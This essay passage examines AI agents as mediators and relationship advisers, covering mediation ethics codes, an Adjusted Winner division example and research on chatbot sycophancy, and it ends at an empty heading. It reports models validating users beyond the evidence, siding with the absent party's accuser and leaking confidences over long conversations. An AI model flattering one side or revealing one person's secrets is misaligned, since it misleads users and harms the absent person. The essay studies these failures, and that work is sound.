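Reframing means restating a complaint so the other person can respond to it without defending themselves. If Ben says "you've already decided, and I'm just luggage", the mediator might say that he wants a real say in whether and when they go. When the talk turns to solutions, the mediator encourages the couple to suggest options. The mediator may also propose some, as long as both people know they can refuse. At the end, the mediator writes down what they have agreed, tells them an independent lawyer should review it, and offers them time to think before they sign.

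An AI system can already do most of a mediator's talking and writing. It can hear each person at any hour, restate what they said, list options and draft the agreement. Reading people is harder. Ben may be quiet because he is thinking or because he has given up, and if he has given up, his eventual "yes" means little. Private meetings are also risky, because in the office tests of shared agents, models usually got worse at protecting information as a conversation went on.

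### What a mediator owes both people

The older *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, cover mediation of every kind. They begin with self-determination, meaning that each person makes a voluntary and informed choice about both the process and the result. They forbid mediators to undermine that choice for the sake of a higher settlement rate. A company that trained its mediator agent to maximise the share of conversations ending in agreement would be training it to put the settlement rate ahead of that choice.

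The mediator must also be impartial, and must withdraw if that becomes impossible. Any past or present relationship with one of the parties can create a conflict of interest. Ana's own assistant has one, because it has processed her email and two years of her complaints about Ben. The 2005 code would let it go ahead if it disclosed the relationship and both of them agreed, provided the conflict didn't undermine the mediation itself. AFCC asks for a written waiver, and asks a mediator who is in fact partial to withdraw whatever the couple want. Ben has no good way to judge how much Ana's history affects the agent's replies, so a new account with no memory of either of them is safer. Who pays for it matters less, since the code accepts unequal fees as long as they don't affect the mediator's conduct.

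AFCC's 2025 revision gives mediators separate duties to ensure that decisions are free and that they are informed. Even without pressure, Ben could choose badly if he doesn't know that Ana's employer would hold the job until August. Mediators have grounds to suspend the talks if they discover that one person is withholding information the other needs. They may supply information within their competence but not legal advice or therapy, both of which a general-purpose chatbot will readily offer.

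Under the 2005 code, a mediator may not pass on what someone said in a private session, "directly or indirectly", without that person's consent. The code also requires both parties' consent before a mediator takes on another role in the same dispute. A chatbot that mediates between Ana and Ben in the evening and helps Ana sharpen her arguments the next morning would break that rule unless Ben had agreed.

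### When Ben accepts a poor deal

Suppose Ben, worn out, agrees to the full move and asks for nothing in return, though Ana would gladly have paid for a trip home every month. Nobody has lied or made a threat. Should the agent write the agreement down as it stands?

Mediators have argued over this kind of case since 1981. Susskind (1981), in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, wrote about environmental disputes, where the people at the table can reach a deal that harms people who aren't there. Stulberg's reply, *Mediation Theory and Practice* (1981), lists what Susskind wanted mediators to worry about, including groups with no representative, gains that both sides have missed, and the long-term or spillover effects of a settlement. Stulberg objected that once mediators pursue aims like these, nobody can predict what they will do. On this view, a commitment to neutrality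 is what makes a mediator act responsibly. Stulberg (2012) returned to the dispute, warning that a mediator who isn't neutral may be no different from a bully or a philosopher king.

An agent built on Susskind's view would tell Ana and Ben that they seem to have missed a better deal. It would ask how the arrangement will look in five years and whether it affects anyone else. An agent built on Stulberg's view would check that Ben understands what he is agreeing to and knows he can refuse. If so, it would write the agreement down even if the terms looked poor.

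The two professional codes fall between these positions. The 2005 code requires a fair procedure but doesn't make the mediator responsible for the terms. The AFCC code goes a little further, and its reasons to stop include an agreement that the mediator reasonably believes to be unconscionable or unsafe. But "unconscionable" roughly means so one-sided that a court might refuse to enforce it, and moving house without negotiating for train tickets is far less one-sided than that. On children, the AFCC code is closer to Susskind, because it requires the mediator to help parents discuss the child's best interests, although the child is not a party and does not decide. Adult siblings arranging their father's care need similar help discussing his interests if he isn't part of the conversation.

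A lawyer's review at the end may come too late to help Ben. Flaccus, in *Mediation of Divorce Disputes*, warns that clients with unequal bargaining power may accept unfair agreements in mediation and then resist changing them, even on their own lawyer's advice. The agent should therefore raise any doubts before the couple settle.

Ben's acceptance is also weak evidence that he is content. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), language models played both the parties and the mediator in 330 real civil disputes, taken from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. The researchers ran more than 14,000 simulations and gave every party the same bargaining style in some.

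| Style of all parties | Mediations in which everyone accepted | Satisfaction (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborating | 99% | 61.1 |
| Compromising | 99% | 58.7 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 53.4 |
| Avoiding | 37% | 44.7 |
| Competing | 11% | 35.0 |

Accommodating parties, who put the other side first, accepted almost as often as compromising ones but were less satisfied. The gap in satisfaction is only about five points, and satisfaction was the least reliable measure. Legal experts who rated the same cases agreed poorly with the model and no better with each other. Still, the pattern is familiar from couples in which one person says yes to keep the peace.

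The simulated mediator had two weaknesses. Legal experts compared 20 of the simulated mediations with versions that other experts had reconstructed by hand. They saw no difference on most points, but on the mediator's attention to fairness they preferred the human version in five cases and the simulated one in two. Even with a legal search tool, the mediator found only about 36 percent of the legal provisions that experts considered relevant. Newer models would probably find more, but a mediator agent that misses most of the relevant law can sound confident while leaving both people badly informed.

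Stulberg's objection is stronger against an AI mediator than against a human one. Du found that models given no rule give different answers about what is fair, and that the same model may change its answer when asked again. An agent that steered Ben towards its own idea of a fair deal would be unpredictable, as Stulberg feared. But part of Susskind's list requires no theory of fairness. If both people would prefer the move to include trips home, pointing this out favours neither. The agent can ask them both whether they have thought about visits, without revealing anything Ana said in private. It can also ask Ben privately whether he is happy with the terms. If he says yes and understands them, the agent should write them down.

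### Six hours of mediation, twelve years later

The best evidence that mediation has long-term benefits comes from a randomised trial with separated parents in Charlottesville, Virginia. Emery's *Child Custody Mediation* (2012), a set of workshop slides, describes the design. All the families had filed for a contested custody hearing, which put them among the most hostile tenth or so. The researchers assigned 35 families to mediation and 36 to the usual legal process. A man and a woman mediated together, over three two-hour sessions on average. They mediated only issues about the children and child support, but also talked to parents about grief and anger.

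The agreements were similar in the mediation and litigation groups. Children spent about as many days with each parent, and child support did not differ, although joint legal custody was more common after mediation. Parents' feelings about the result differed more. In the litigation group, the more one parent felt they had won, the less the other did (a correlation of −0.47), while after mediation, parents tended to feel that they had both won or both lost (+0.33).

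Twelve years later, Emery and colleagues (2001), in *Child Custody Mediation and Litigation*, traced 52 parents who had mediated and 48 who had not. Among parents who did not live with their children, 30 percent of the mediation group saw them at least weekly, compared with 9 percent of the others. Fifteen percent of the mediation group had seen them once or not at all in the past year, compared with 39 percent of the others. Families who mediated had also changed their arrangements more often, 1.4 times on average compared with 0.3. *Child Custody Mediation and Litigation* interprets most of these changes as flexibility rather than instability, since the extra contact brought no extra conflict between the parents. Fathers remained much more satisfied if they had mediated, while mothers' satisfaction hardly differed. The children's mental health did not differ overall between the two groups.

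Since the terms were so similar, Emery attributes the later differences to the process, in which parents had a say, learned what their children needed, and got some practice at working together. If this is right, an agent that only found good terms would miss most of the benefit. But the trial was small and couldn't isolate the effect of each part of the process, and Emery also suggests that the mediators' enthusiasm may have helped. The trial also compared mediation with going to court, whereas Ana and Ben would otherwise keep arguing at home, so they may have less to gain.

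### An AI mediator and a basketball jersey

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared an AI mediator with a human mediator and with no mediator. In the study, 164 people in the United States each played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer played by GPT-4o. The buyer believes they received the wrong basketball jersey, the seller blames the buyer for misreading the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. Each seller got an AI mediator based on GPT-5, an untrained human mediator recruited online, or no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about the refund, the reviews and an apology.

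| | AI mediator | Human novice | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended without agreement | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Interventions per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | – |
| Openings used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | – |

The differences in the rate of failed talks could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that AI mediation produces more agreements. The AI mediator did calm the sellers somewhat. On a scale from 0 to 1, the negative emotion in their messages fell from 0.24 before it spoke to 0.18 afterwards, while the human mediators made no significant difference. Another language model scored these emotions, and its ratings matched people's moderately well for anger and not at all for fear.

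The AI mediator's clearest advantage was in proposing trades. A typical message from a human mediator told both sides that they would have to compromise, while the AI suggested, for example, that the buyer return the jersey at their own cost for a full refund and that both sides update their reviews. When the two sides had different priorities, their combined gains also seemed higher with the AI mediator than with a human one, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

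Hale and Gratch acknowledge that trained mediators might have done far better than the novices. A bigger limitation for Ana and Ben's case is that the seller was playing a role, against a machine, over a jersey that didn't exist, and could walk away having lost only a small bonus. Hale and Gratch also note that an AI mediator that suggests so many solutions leans towards what mediators call the evaluative style, rather than simply helping people talk. Two tired people may well accept a sensible-sounding package just because it's offered, which makes it unclear whether the agreement is theirs or the mediator's.

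The trials with real couples described earlier covered only tasks that resemble single steps of mediation. Softening hostile messages is a kind of reframing, and comparing two accounts of an old argument is similar to hearing each side. No trial asked an AI system to take a couple from a live dispute to a written agreement, which is where Ben's consent would be at stake.

### When to speak

A mediator should step in before people say things they can't take back, but not so early that they lose the chance to work things out themselves. In *CC-MEDIATION*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can choose the right moment. They used a language model to write 1,661 conversations in which two people from different countries fall out over a question of values, such as what makes a good neighbour. Six models then read 158 of these and named the turn at which a mediator should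 step in. The models were right 11.3 to 35.8 percent of the time, compared with about 16.7 percent for random guessing.

Five of the six models usually stepped in too early. The turns they chose contained less conflict language than the other turns, which suggests that they relied more on position in the conversation than on what people were saying. Asking the models to reason step by step made five of them worse. Training on similar conversations greatly improved performance, with three small models reaching 92 to 98 percent.

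The models date from 2024, so current ones may do better. The near-perfect scores after training are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the correct turn was wherever the script had inserted the conflict, and a model can learn how scripts are put together. Real arguments have no such answer key. The benchmark also rewards a mediator for shifting one speaker's attitude, which is a poor measure of success for a neutral agent because it should not decide whether Ana or Ben needs to change.

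*Simulating Couple Conflict* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with two experienced couples therapists, who said that a noticeable shift in the clients' emotions is a key signal to step in. The paper presents a simulated couple in which one partner criticises and the other withdraws. In a test with 21 licensed therapists, participants found it more realistic than a version built on a simple prompt. The simulation is meant for training human therapists, but a developer could also use it to test whether a mediator agent notices when the withdrawn partner has stopped taking part. Failing that test would be a good reason to keep the agent away from real couples, though passing would be weaker evidence that it is ready for them, since a real partner may be harder to read than a simulated one.

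### Dividing a flat, some savings and a car

When a dispute is about dividing things, a mediator agent can offer a worked-out procedure such as Adjusted Winner, which Steven Brams and Alan Taylor devised in the 1990s. Suppose Ana takes the job, Ben stays, and they separate. Each of them privately divides 100 points among the things they own together.

| | Flat | Savings | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 25 | 15 |
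| Ben | 45 | 30 | 25 |

Each item first goes to whoever gave it more points. Ana gets the flat, worth 60 to her, and Ben gets the savings and the car, worth 55 to him. Ana is ahead, so she passes part of something to Ben until they are level. If she had won several items, she would start with the one where her points exceeded his by the smallest ratio. Here she has only the flat. If $x$ is the fraction that moves to Ben, they are level when

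$$60(1-x) = 55 + 45x$$

which gives $x = 5/105$, or about 4.8 percent. Each of them ends up with 57.1 points. If the flat is worth £300,000, Ben keeps a stake of about £14,300 in it. Splitting everything down the middle would have given them 50 points each. When both people report honestly, neither would swap their share for the other's, and no other division would be better for both.

Now suppose the agent lets slip Ana's points. Ben reports 59 for the flat, 25.5 for the savings and 15.5 for the car, just on his side of her numbers in each case. He still wins the same two items, but they now appear to be worth only 41 to him, so Ana has to hand over more of the flat:

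$$60(1-x) = 41 + 59x$$

This time $x$ is about 16 percent. Ana gets 50.4 points, and Ben gets 55 + 45 × 0.16, or 62.2, by his real valuation. By the valuation he reported, Ben also gets 50.4, so the division looks equal and gives Ana no reason to be suspicious. Ben gains about 5 points by misreporting and Ana loses 6.7, so if his caring weight were above 0.75, he wouldn't want to misreport even if he knew her valuations. People who are separating often care less than that about each other's outcome.

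Without the leak, exaggerating is risky. If Ben guesses wrong and reports 62, 24 and 14, he wins the flat, which he didn't especially want, and loses the savings and the car. After the adjustment he has 36.9 points by his real valuation, 20 fewer than if he had reported honestly. If both valuations leak, both people can lose. For example, if Ana expects Ben to report honestly and misreports her valuation as 46, 29.5 and 24.5, while he reports 59, 25.5 and 15.5, each item goes to the wrong person. Both end up with 42.9 points, which is worse than splitting everything in half.

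The mediator's duty of secrecy therefore affects who gets what, as well as how safe people feel. A mediator can easily break it without quoting anybody. If the agent asks Ben whether he would take the savings and the car in exchange for leaving Ana the flat, he learns what she wants most. Hale and Gratch's AI mediator excelled at suggesting trade-offs, and all such suggestions reveal some information about what the other person wants. Even the final division reveals some. Ben knows his own points, so once he sees that 4.8 percent of the flat is his, he can work out that Ana gave it exactly 60. The agent should collect both sets of points before it suggests any trades, and refuse to run the procedure again with new numbers unless both people agree. A human mediator might balk at a second run, but software can do one with almost no effort, and Ben could present it as just trying something out.

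Siblings dividing the contents of a parent's house could use the same method, as could cofounders winding up a company. It can't settle whether a couple should move, because a move can't be split by percentage. It also protects close principals less well than strangers. After years together, Ben knows that Ana loves the flat, even without a leak. If he is confident only that she will give the flat more than 50 points, the savings fewer than 28 and the car fewer than 22, he can safely report 50, 28 and 22, and he will come away with 59.1.

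## How an agent that hears one side makes a quarrel worse

A chatbot that one person consults alone hears only that person's side of a quarrel, whereas a mediator hears from both people before suggesting anything. Nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked AI for relationship advice, according to a survey cited in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

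### From one bad evening to two dossiers

Suppose Ana and Ben argue about the job after dinner. She complains that he hasn't looked at any flats in the new city. He says "do what you want" and goes to bed. Ana then describes the evening to her assistant. She doesn't lie, but she leaves out that she has already told her parents that she and Ben are moving, because she doesn't think it's relevant.

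The assistant agrees that Ben's reaction was hurtful and that she deserves a partner who supports her career. When she mentions two similar evenings, it labels the pattern, perhaps as "toxic" or as "gaslighting", which means manipulating someone into doubting their own memory or sanity. Ben would find it easier to apologise for walking out of a conversation than for being a toxic person, so he will probably dispute the label.

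Ana then asks for help with a message and gets four well-organised paragraphs, with dates, the label and a list of what has to change. Without help she might have given up after two angry lines and gone to sleep. Ben reads the message at breakfast and pastes it into his own assistant, along with his side of the story, in which Ana announces decisions and punishes him for hesitating. His assistant calls her message controlling and helps him answer it point by point. By evening each has a document about the other's faults. Neither mentions that Ana could start the job in August, which might have settled the argument.

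### How three grievances become 96 percent

Ana's assistant has made a mistake about evidence. Suppose it starts with no view on whether the trouble is mainly Ben's fault or mainly Ana's, so the odds are even. Ana lists three grievances: Ben won't look at flats, he walked out of a conversation, and he joked about her job in front of friends. The assistant treats each of these as three times likelier if Ben is mainly at fault. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, multiplies the odds by that ratio for each independent piece of evidence:

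$$1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$$

The odds against Ben are now 27 to 1, which is a probability of 27/28, or about 96 percent.

A ratio of 3 might be reasonable if somebody had picked three evenings at random and found Ben behaving badly on all of them. But the assistant knows only that Ana, who was angry, listed three complaints, and almost anyone who has lived with another person for years could do that. If she would have listed three whoever was at fault, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. If she was certain to list three when Ben was at fault and 90 percent likely to when he wasn't, the ratio is 1/0.9, and the probability that Ben was at fault rises only from 50 to 53 percent.

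Ben's assistant can make the same mistake in the other direction.

| What the agent hears and assumes | Odds that Ben is mainly at fault | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's three grievances, each with a ratio of 3 | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| Ben's three grievances, each with a ratio of 3 | 1 to 27 | 4% |
| Both lists, with the same ratios | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Ana's list, if she would have found three grievances anyway | 1 to 1 | 50% |

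An agent that hears both lists still reasons badly, but its two mistakes cancel out and it returns to even odds. They cancel only if the lists are equally long. If Ana gives five grievances and Ben gives two, the same method again puts the odds against Ben at 27 to 1, so the agent favors whoever complains more.

Some one-sided accounts contain strong evidence. Most people can't truthfully say their partner hit them or took away their bank card, and few would invent it, so a report like that should change an agent's view a great deal. An agent that insisted on staying balanced could harm an abused person. Ana's admissions against herself are also informative. If she says she told her parents about the move before Ben had agreed to it, she probably isn't making that up.

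### What agreement does to an apology

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or validate the person it is talking to more than the evidence supports. In a paper published in *Science* on March 26, 2026, Cheng and colleagues first measured how common it was by giving 11 models 11,587 prompts. On average, the models endorsed what people had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than human advisers did.

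The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but the models still sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases on average. Ana may well take an assistant's approval as proof that she is right, but it is weak evidence. Even if a model with that record sided with everyone who was in the right, it would approve of them only about twice as often as it approved of people in the wrong, so its approval would raise the chance that Ana is right from 50 percent to 66 percent.

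Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how such agreement affects the people who receive it.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| The dispute | Imagined | Imagined | A real one from the participant's past |
| What varied besides agreement | A warm or a machine-like tone | Whether participants thought a person or an AI had replied | Nothing |
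| Rise in feeling "in the right" | 62% | 43% | 25% |
| Fall in willingness to repair the conflict | 28% | 21% | 10% |

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the forum, including ones over household responsibilities and with extended family. They then read one reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, people had eight exchanges with a chatbot about a conflict of their own. The researchers measured willingness to repair by asking participants whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves.

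Agreement also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault in their letters to the other person. Of those who had received agreement, 50 percent did so, compared with 75 percent of those who had received criticism. Neither a cooler tone nor knowing that an AI had written the reply reduced the effect on people's judgement. Participants who considered the adviser objective were influenced more, and many described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

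Across the experiments, people also rated agreeable replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality and trusted the agreeable adviser more. In the first and third experiments, they were 13 percent more willing to use it again. A company that trains on users' ratings could therefore make its models more sycophantic without intending to.

The 10 percent drop is the most relevant figure for Ana and Ben because it comes from real disputes. It amounts to about half a point on a seven-point scale, and it measures people's intentions, not what they went on to do. It also comes from comparing a chatbot that backed people with one that criticised them, rather than with a neutral one. According to the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title with only two of the three experiments, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable,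 justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may have come from the criticism, which could have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been on their own.

The real disputes also had no independent verdict. The researchers asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. For them, being less willing to apologise might have been an improvement. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because the forum had judged all four, but participants didn't have to deal with the other person afterwards.

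### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral chatbot for comparison. They had one model write a reply, then removed any validating language from it. Their five main studies involved 3,075 people, and the largest followed 1,364 of them for three weeks. Those in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters such as relationships and habits. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering, or had already done, something possibly unwise, so that automatic agreement could do harm.

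By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues link the lower satisfaction to how users compared the chatbot with other people. The neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13. Ben has to ask Ana what she means and sometimes gets it wrong, so after three weeks with a chatbot that seems to understand her at once, she may find him harder to talk to.

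The difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory. But because assignment was random, the difference is unlikely to reflect who chooses to confide in chatbots. The chatbot also had no memory of earlier conversations, while current assistants often do.

An additional experiment with 1,099 people gives the best reason to doubt the simplest account of escalation, in which people who discuss a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot come away thinking worse of the other person. Ibrahim and colleagues suspected this might happen, but one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not increase blame or reduce people's ability to see the other side, compared with the neutral chatbot. This doesn't directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, because someone can feel more justified without blaming the other person more. But it suggests that part of the effect in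 *Science* came from the critical chatbot. The experiment also didn't test the effect of many conversations about the same partner, which Ana would probably have with her chatbot.

In another of the studies, 592 people talked through a problem with a chatbot and then thought about raising it with someone they would normally confide in. After talking to the sycophantic version, they felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough, and expected that making themselves understood would take more effort. Both effects were larger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner. So Ana may be less likely to call her sister, who knows Ben and might have told her she was being unfair.

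### What Anthropic found in its own chats

Experiments can't show how often assistants behave this way with ordinary users. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), published on April 30, examined real conversations with an automated tool designed to protect users' privacy. The company sampled a million chats from March and April and kept those from about 639,000 different users. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 12 percent of those, or some 4,500 conversations, were mainly about relationships.

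Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of all the guidance conversations but in 25 percent of those about relationships. Only spirituality had a higher rate, at 38 percent, though there were far fewer of those conversations. In one common form, Claude agreed outright that the absent person was in the wrong, having heard only the user's account. In another, it read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user hoped it was there.

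Users pushed back on Claude more often about relationships than about anything else, in 21 percent of conversations compared with an average of 15 percent in other areas. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations with pushback and 9 percent of those without. Anthropic's explanation is that pushback, combined with hearing only one side, makes it harder for a model trained to be helpful and empathetic to stay neutral.

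The combination must matter more than the amount of pushback. If pushback raised the rate by the same nine points in every subject, the extra six percentage points of pushback in relationship conversations would add only about half a point, but the gap between relationships and the average is 16 points. Either pushback raises the rate much more in relationship conversations, or the one-sided account causes most of the increase before the user argues.

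Anthropic used these patterns to retrain its models. It wrote artificial conversations about relationships in which users criticised Claude's first assessment or gave a lot of one-sided detail. The model in training gave two answers to each, and a second copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's constitution. To test the new models, the company gave them parts of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, and presented the earlier replies as the new models' own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6 in this test, and Claude Mythos Preview also improved.

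The test is deliberately harder than ordinary use, because a model tends to stay consistent with earlier replies that appear to be its own. So the halving doesn't mean that the 25 percent fell to 12 or 13. Anthropic says it had no version of the model trained without the new data for comparison, so it can't tell how much that data contributed. Its users aren't representative of the population, its automated grader was another Claude model that may have misjudged some chats, and transcripts don't show what people did next. The figures also may not describe the newer models Anthropic has released since.

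### A teacher in Vadodara

In November 2026, newspapers in India reported on a couple whose quarrel seems to have gone much like Ana and Ben's. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Vadodara Couple's Marital Dispute Takes AI Turn, Divorce Suggested* (2026), a private school teacher and his wife had been arguing about employment for six months. He reportedly began asking AI tools for advice about two months before the article appeared. He then allegedly started recording their arguments and asked for a divorce. His wife called a women's helpline, and the couple reconciled after counselling.

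A Gujarati report, Akila News' *પત્‍ની સાથેના ઝઘડા ઉકેલવા AIની મદદ લીધી*, attributes to the wife the claim that AI had advised the recordings. The public therefore has largely her account of what happened, although the AI heard only the husband's. Without the chats, nobody else can tell whether the AI recommended divorce or listed it as one of several options. The dates show that the couple had been quarrelling for about four months before he turned to AI, so it can't have started the trouble. But it may have given him a way to collect evidence against her, which is a bad sign in a marriage whatever the recordings contain.

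LiveLaw's *Mother Alleges Father's Excessive ChatGPT Use Added To Marital Discord* (2026) reported in October that another wife in Gujarat had made a similar allegation in a custody dispute, saying that her husband's heavy reliance on ChatGPT had contributed to their problems. The court refused to change her custody of their daughter, but that doesn't confirm her allegation.

Therapists describe a milder version of the same problem. In bdnews24's *Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* (2026), which draws on an article in The Independent, the psychotherapist Elinor Harvey reports a sharp rise over six months in clients who bring up AI when discussing their relationships. Therapists warn that quoting a chatbot during an argument makes the other person feel outnumbered. Steven Buchwald, who manages a counselling practice in Manhattan, adds that asking AI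 who is right can briefly reassure a person and make it harder for the couple to make up.

### What reaches the lawyers

If a couple separates, the messages may turn into court papers. *People Are Using AI for Divorce Advice* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports a spring survey of 133 lawyers at Cordell & Cordell, an American family-law firm. Eighty percent said clients had sent them letters, draft court papers or strategy suggestions that the lawyers believed came from AI. The survey doesn't show what share of clients did this, since a lawyer needed only one such client to say yes, and the lawyers were guessing whether AI had written the material.

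*AI används för att ge råd i skilsmässor* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish summary of the same story, describes a business owner who wanted to pay his former partner less maintenance. A chatbot told him he had a good chance of winning. His finances were more complicated than its answer accounted for, and he needed more lawyers and a forensic accountant before the court began to reconsider the payments. The chatbot may have been right that he had a case, but it didn't tell him how much pursuing it would cost.

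The same article mentions a Florida man who represented himself in his divorce and filed at least 145 motions. In May an appeals court ordered that his future filings be rejected unless a lawyer signed them. Stenlund doesn't say how many of the motions AI helped write, but lawyers worry that people will use it to overwhelm the other side with baseless filings, which someone has to read and may have to pay a lawyer to answer. A long message to a partner creates a similar but smaller burden.

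Family lawyers mostly meet people whose relationships have already failed, and newspapers choose unusual stories, so their accounts leave out couples who used a chatbot, felt better and made up. People whose relationships are in trouble also have more reason to ask for advice, so AI use and divorce would be linked even if the advice did no harm. The randomised experiments avoid this problem, but they found modest changes in attitudes and intentions. They don't show that AI breaks up couples who would otherwise have stayed together.

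Family lawyer Damian Turco calls AI's impact on the field overwhelmingly positive, while another, Bettina Hindin, warns clients about unrealistic expectations (Stashenko, 2026). Both could be right, because AI can handle divorce paperwork well and still encourage someone to expect too much. Bassett argues in *Why advisers must warn divorcing clients about AI-generated assumptions* that people going through a divorce want reassurance as well as quick answers, and that AI confidently supplies both.

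### Friends take sides too

Ana might get the same loyal agreement from her best friend, and a sycophantic friend can do harm too. In the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, identical words affected people's judgement about as much when participants thought a human had written them.

Friends differ from assistants in other ways. Ana's friend has met Ben, and may remember that Ana told a similar story last spring in which Ana was the one who walked out. The friend will have dinner with him next month, so she has a reason to be fair. She also gets tired of the subject. Above all, Ana knows that her friend is on her side and can allow for it, whereas many participants thought the agreeable chatbot was objective, which made it more influential. The human advisers in the *Science* comparison were also less likely than the chatbots to endorse what people did, but they were forum users and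 newspaper columnists, who may be blunter than a close friend.

People also use AI to calm down, and someone who vents to it might otherwise have shouted at their partner. The therapists in the bdnews24 article accept that it can help someone manage their emotions or soften a message before sending it. Solicitors Journal's *AI in family law* recommends that separating couples use it to draft replies that stick to practical matters. An AI mediator slightly reduced people's anger in Hale and Gratch's experiment.

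So whether Ana's late-night conversation helps depends a good deal on what she asks. An agreeable assistant can be useful if she wants to know how to bring up flats without starting another fight, because avoiding a fight is good for Ben too. But if she asks whether Ben is being selfish, an assistant that agrees with her is judging him after hearing only her side. She may not notice when she has moved from the first question to the second.

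### Better replies at eleven o'clock

Letting users choose a chatbot's personality is unlikely to solve the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6 percent most wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. The researchers conclude that preventing the harm will depend mainly on how companies build the models. Training like Anthropic's is a start, but a company whose users prefer agreement has a commercial reason to stop before the problem is solved.

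An agent could ask Ana what Ben would say about the evening, or whether he would mention anything that happened beforehand. Her answer would be her version of Ben's view, so it can't replace hearing from him, but it might bring out the phone call to her parents, and it would make her think about him. Looking for an explanation of their results, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. They didn't test whether adding that perspective would undo the harm. Buchwald similarly advises users to ask what they might be missing, and how to say what they feel without assuming the other person's motives.

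When cofounders quarrel, the agent can often check a complaint against written records. If one founder complains that the other agreed to a hire and then denied it, there may be an email or meeting minutes, and the agent should ask for them before drafting an accusation. Siblings caring for their father may have a shared calendar that shows who visited. Couples have fewer records of what they said to each other at home, and the Vadodara case suggests why an agent shouldn't encourage them to start recording their conversations.

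Declining to give a verdict is hard. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. If Ana writes that Ben is impossible and the assistant replies with five tips for dealing with difficult partners, it has implicitly accepted her description. To avoid this, it would have to tell her plainly that it has heard only her side and can't judge who is at fault. It can still say that being left alone in the middle of a conversation hurts, whoever was to blame.

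The agent should still help Ana. She is entitled to write to her partner, and she can write an angry message without help. Refusing would be overcautious, and the agent would lose the chance to improve what she sends. It should instead limit what it adds on its own initiative. It shouldn't diagnose Ben, supply words like "gaslighting" that Ana didn't use, or turn one complaint into a long list. Instead of four paragraphs, it could offer something like: "When you went to bed last night, I felt I was planning this alone. Could we look at two flats on Saturday, and could you tell me what you'd miss most if we moved?"

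If Ana insists on the harsher version, the agent can tell her how Ben is likely to read it, suggest that she wait until morning, and then respect her decision. It should set a limit sooner when she asks for a large amount of writing. A tenth message in one night, or a file of every mistake Ben has made since they met, is unlikely to get her an answer about the flat. Writing such things used to take so much effort that most people stopped. The Florida court restored some of that effort by requiring a lawyer's signature. The agent could restore a little of it by asking Ana, before it writes more, what she hopes Ben will do when he reads it.

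## What an agent may reveal to the other person

After helping Ana through a few bad evenings, her agent knows things about her that Ben doesn't. Some of these are confidences, meaning things one person tells an agent and doesn't want the other to learn. Suppose that after the argument about flats, Ana asks her agent to find a divorce lawyer. She wants to know her legal position before she decides whether to leave, and she books an hour with the lawyer for Thursday afternoon.

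### Where the appointment ends up

Ana told the agent about the lawyer herself, but it could have got this information another way. A speaker in the kitchen might pick up her phone call, or an agent with access to the couple's joint account might find the lawyer's fee on the card statement. The agent would then hold a secret that Ana never chose to share with it, and she might not know.

The software then stores the fact in the chat transcript, Ana's calendar, and perhaps the assistant's summary of her. If she and Ben share an agent, the fact may also go into a memory it uses for both of them. The agent uses the fact in ordinary work, such as keeping Thursday afternoon free or no longer suggesting savings accounts that tie up the couple's money for two years.

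From there Ben could learn of it in several ways. If he asks whether Ana is free on Thursday, the agent might tell him why she isn't. The agent might draft a household budget with a line for legal advice. PrincipalBench counts this kind of written leak separately from a spoken one. Ben might notice that the agent now recommends six-month leases, although he and Ana had asked for two-year ones. Or he might open Ana's laptop and read the conversation.

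### Whose information is it?

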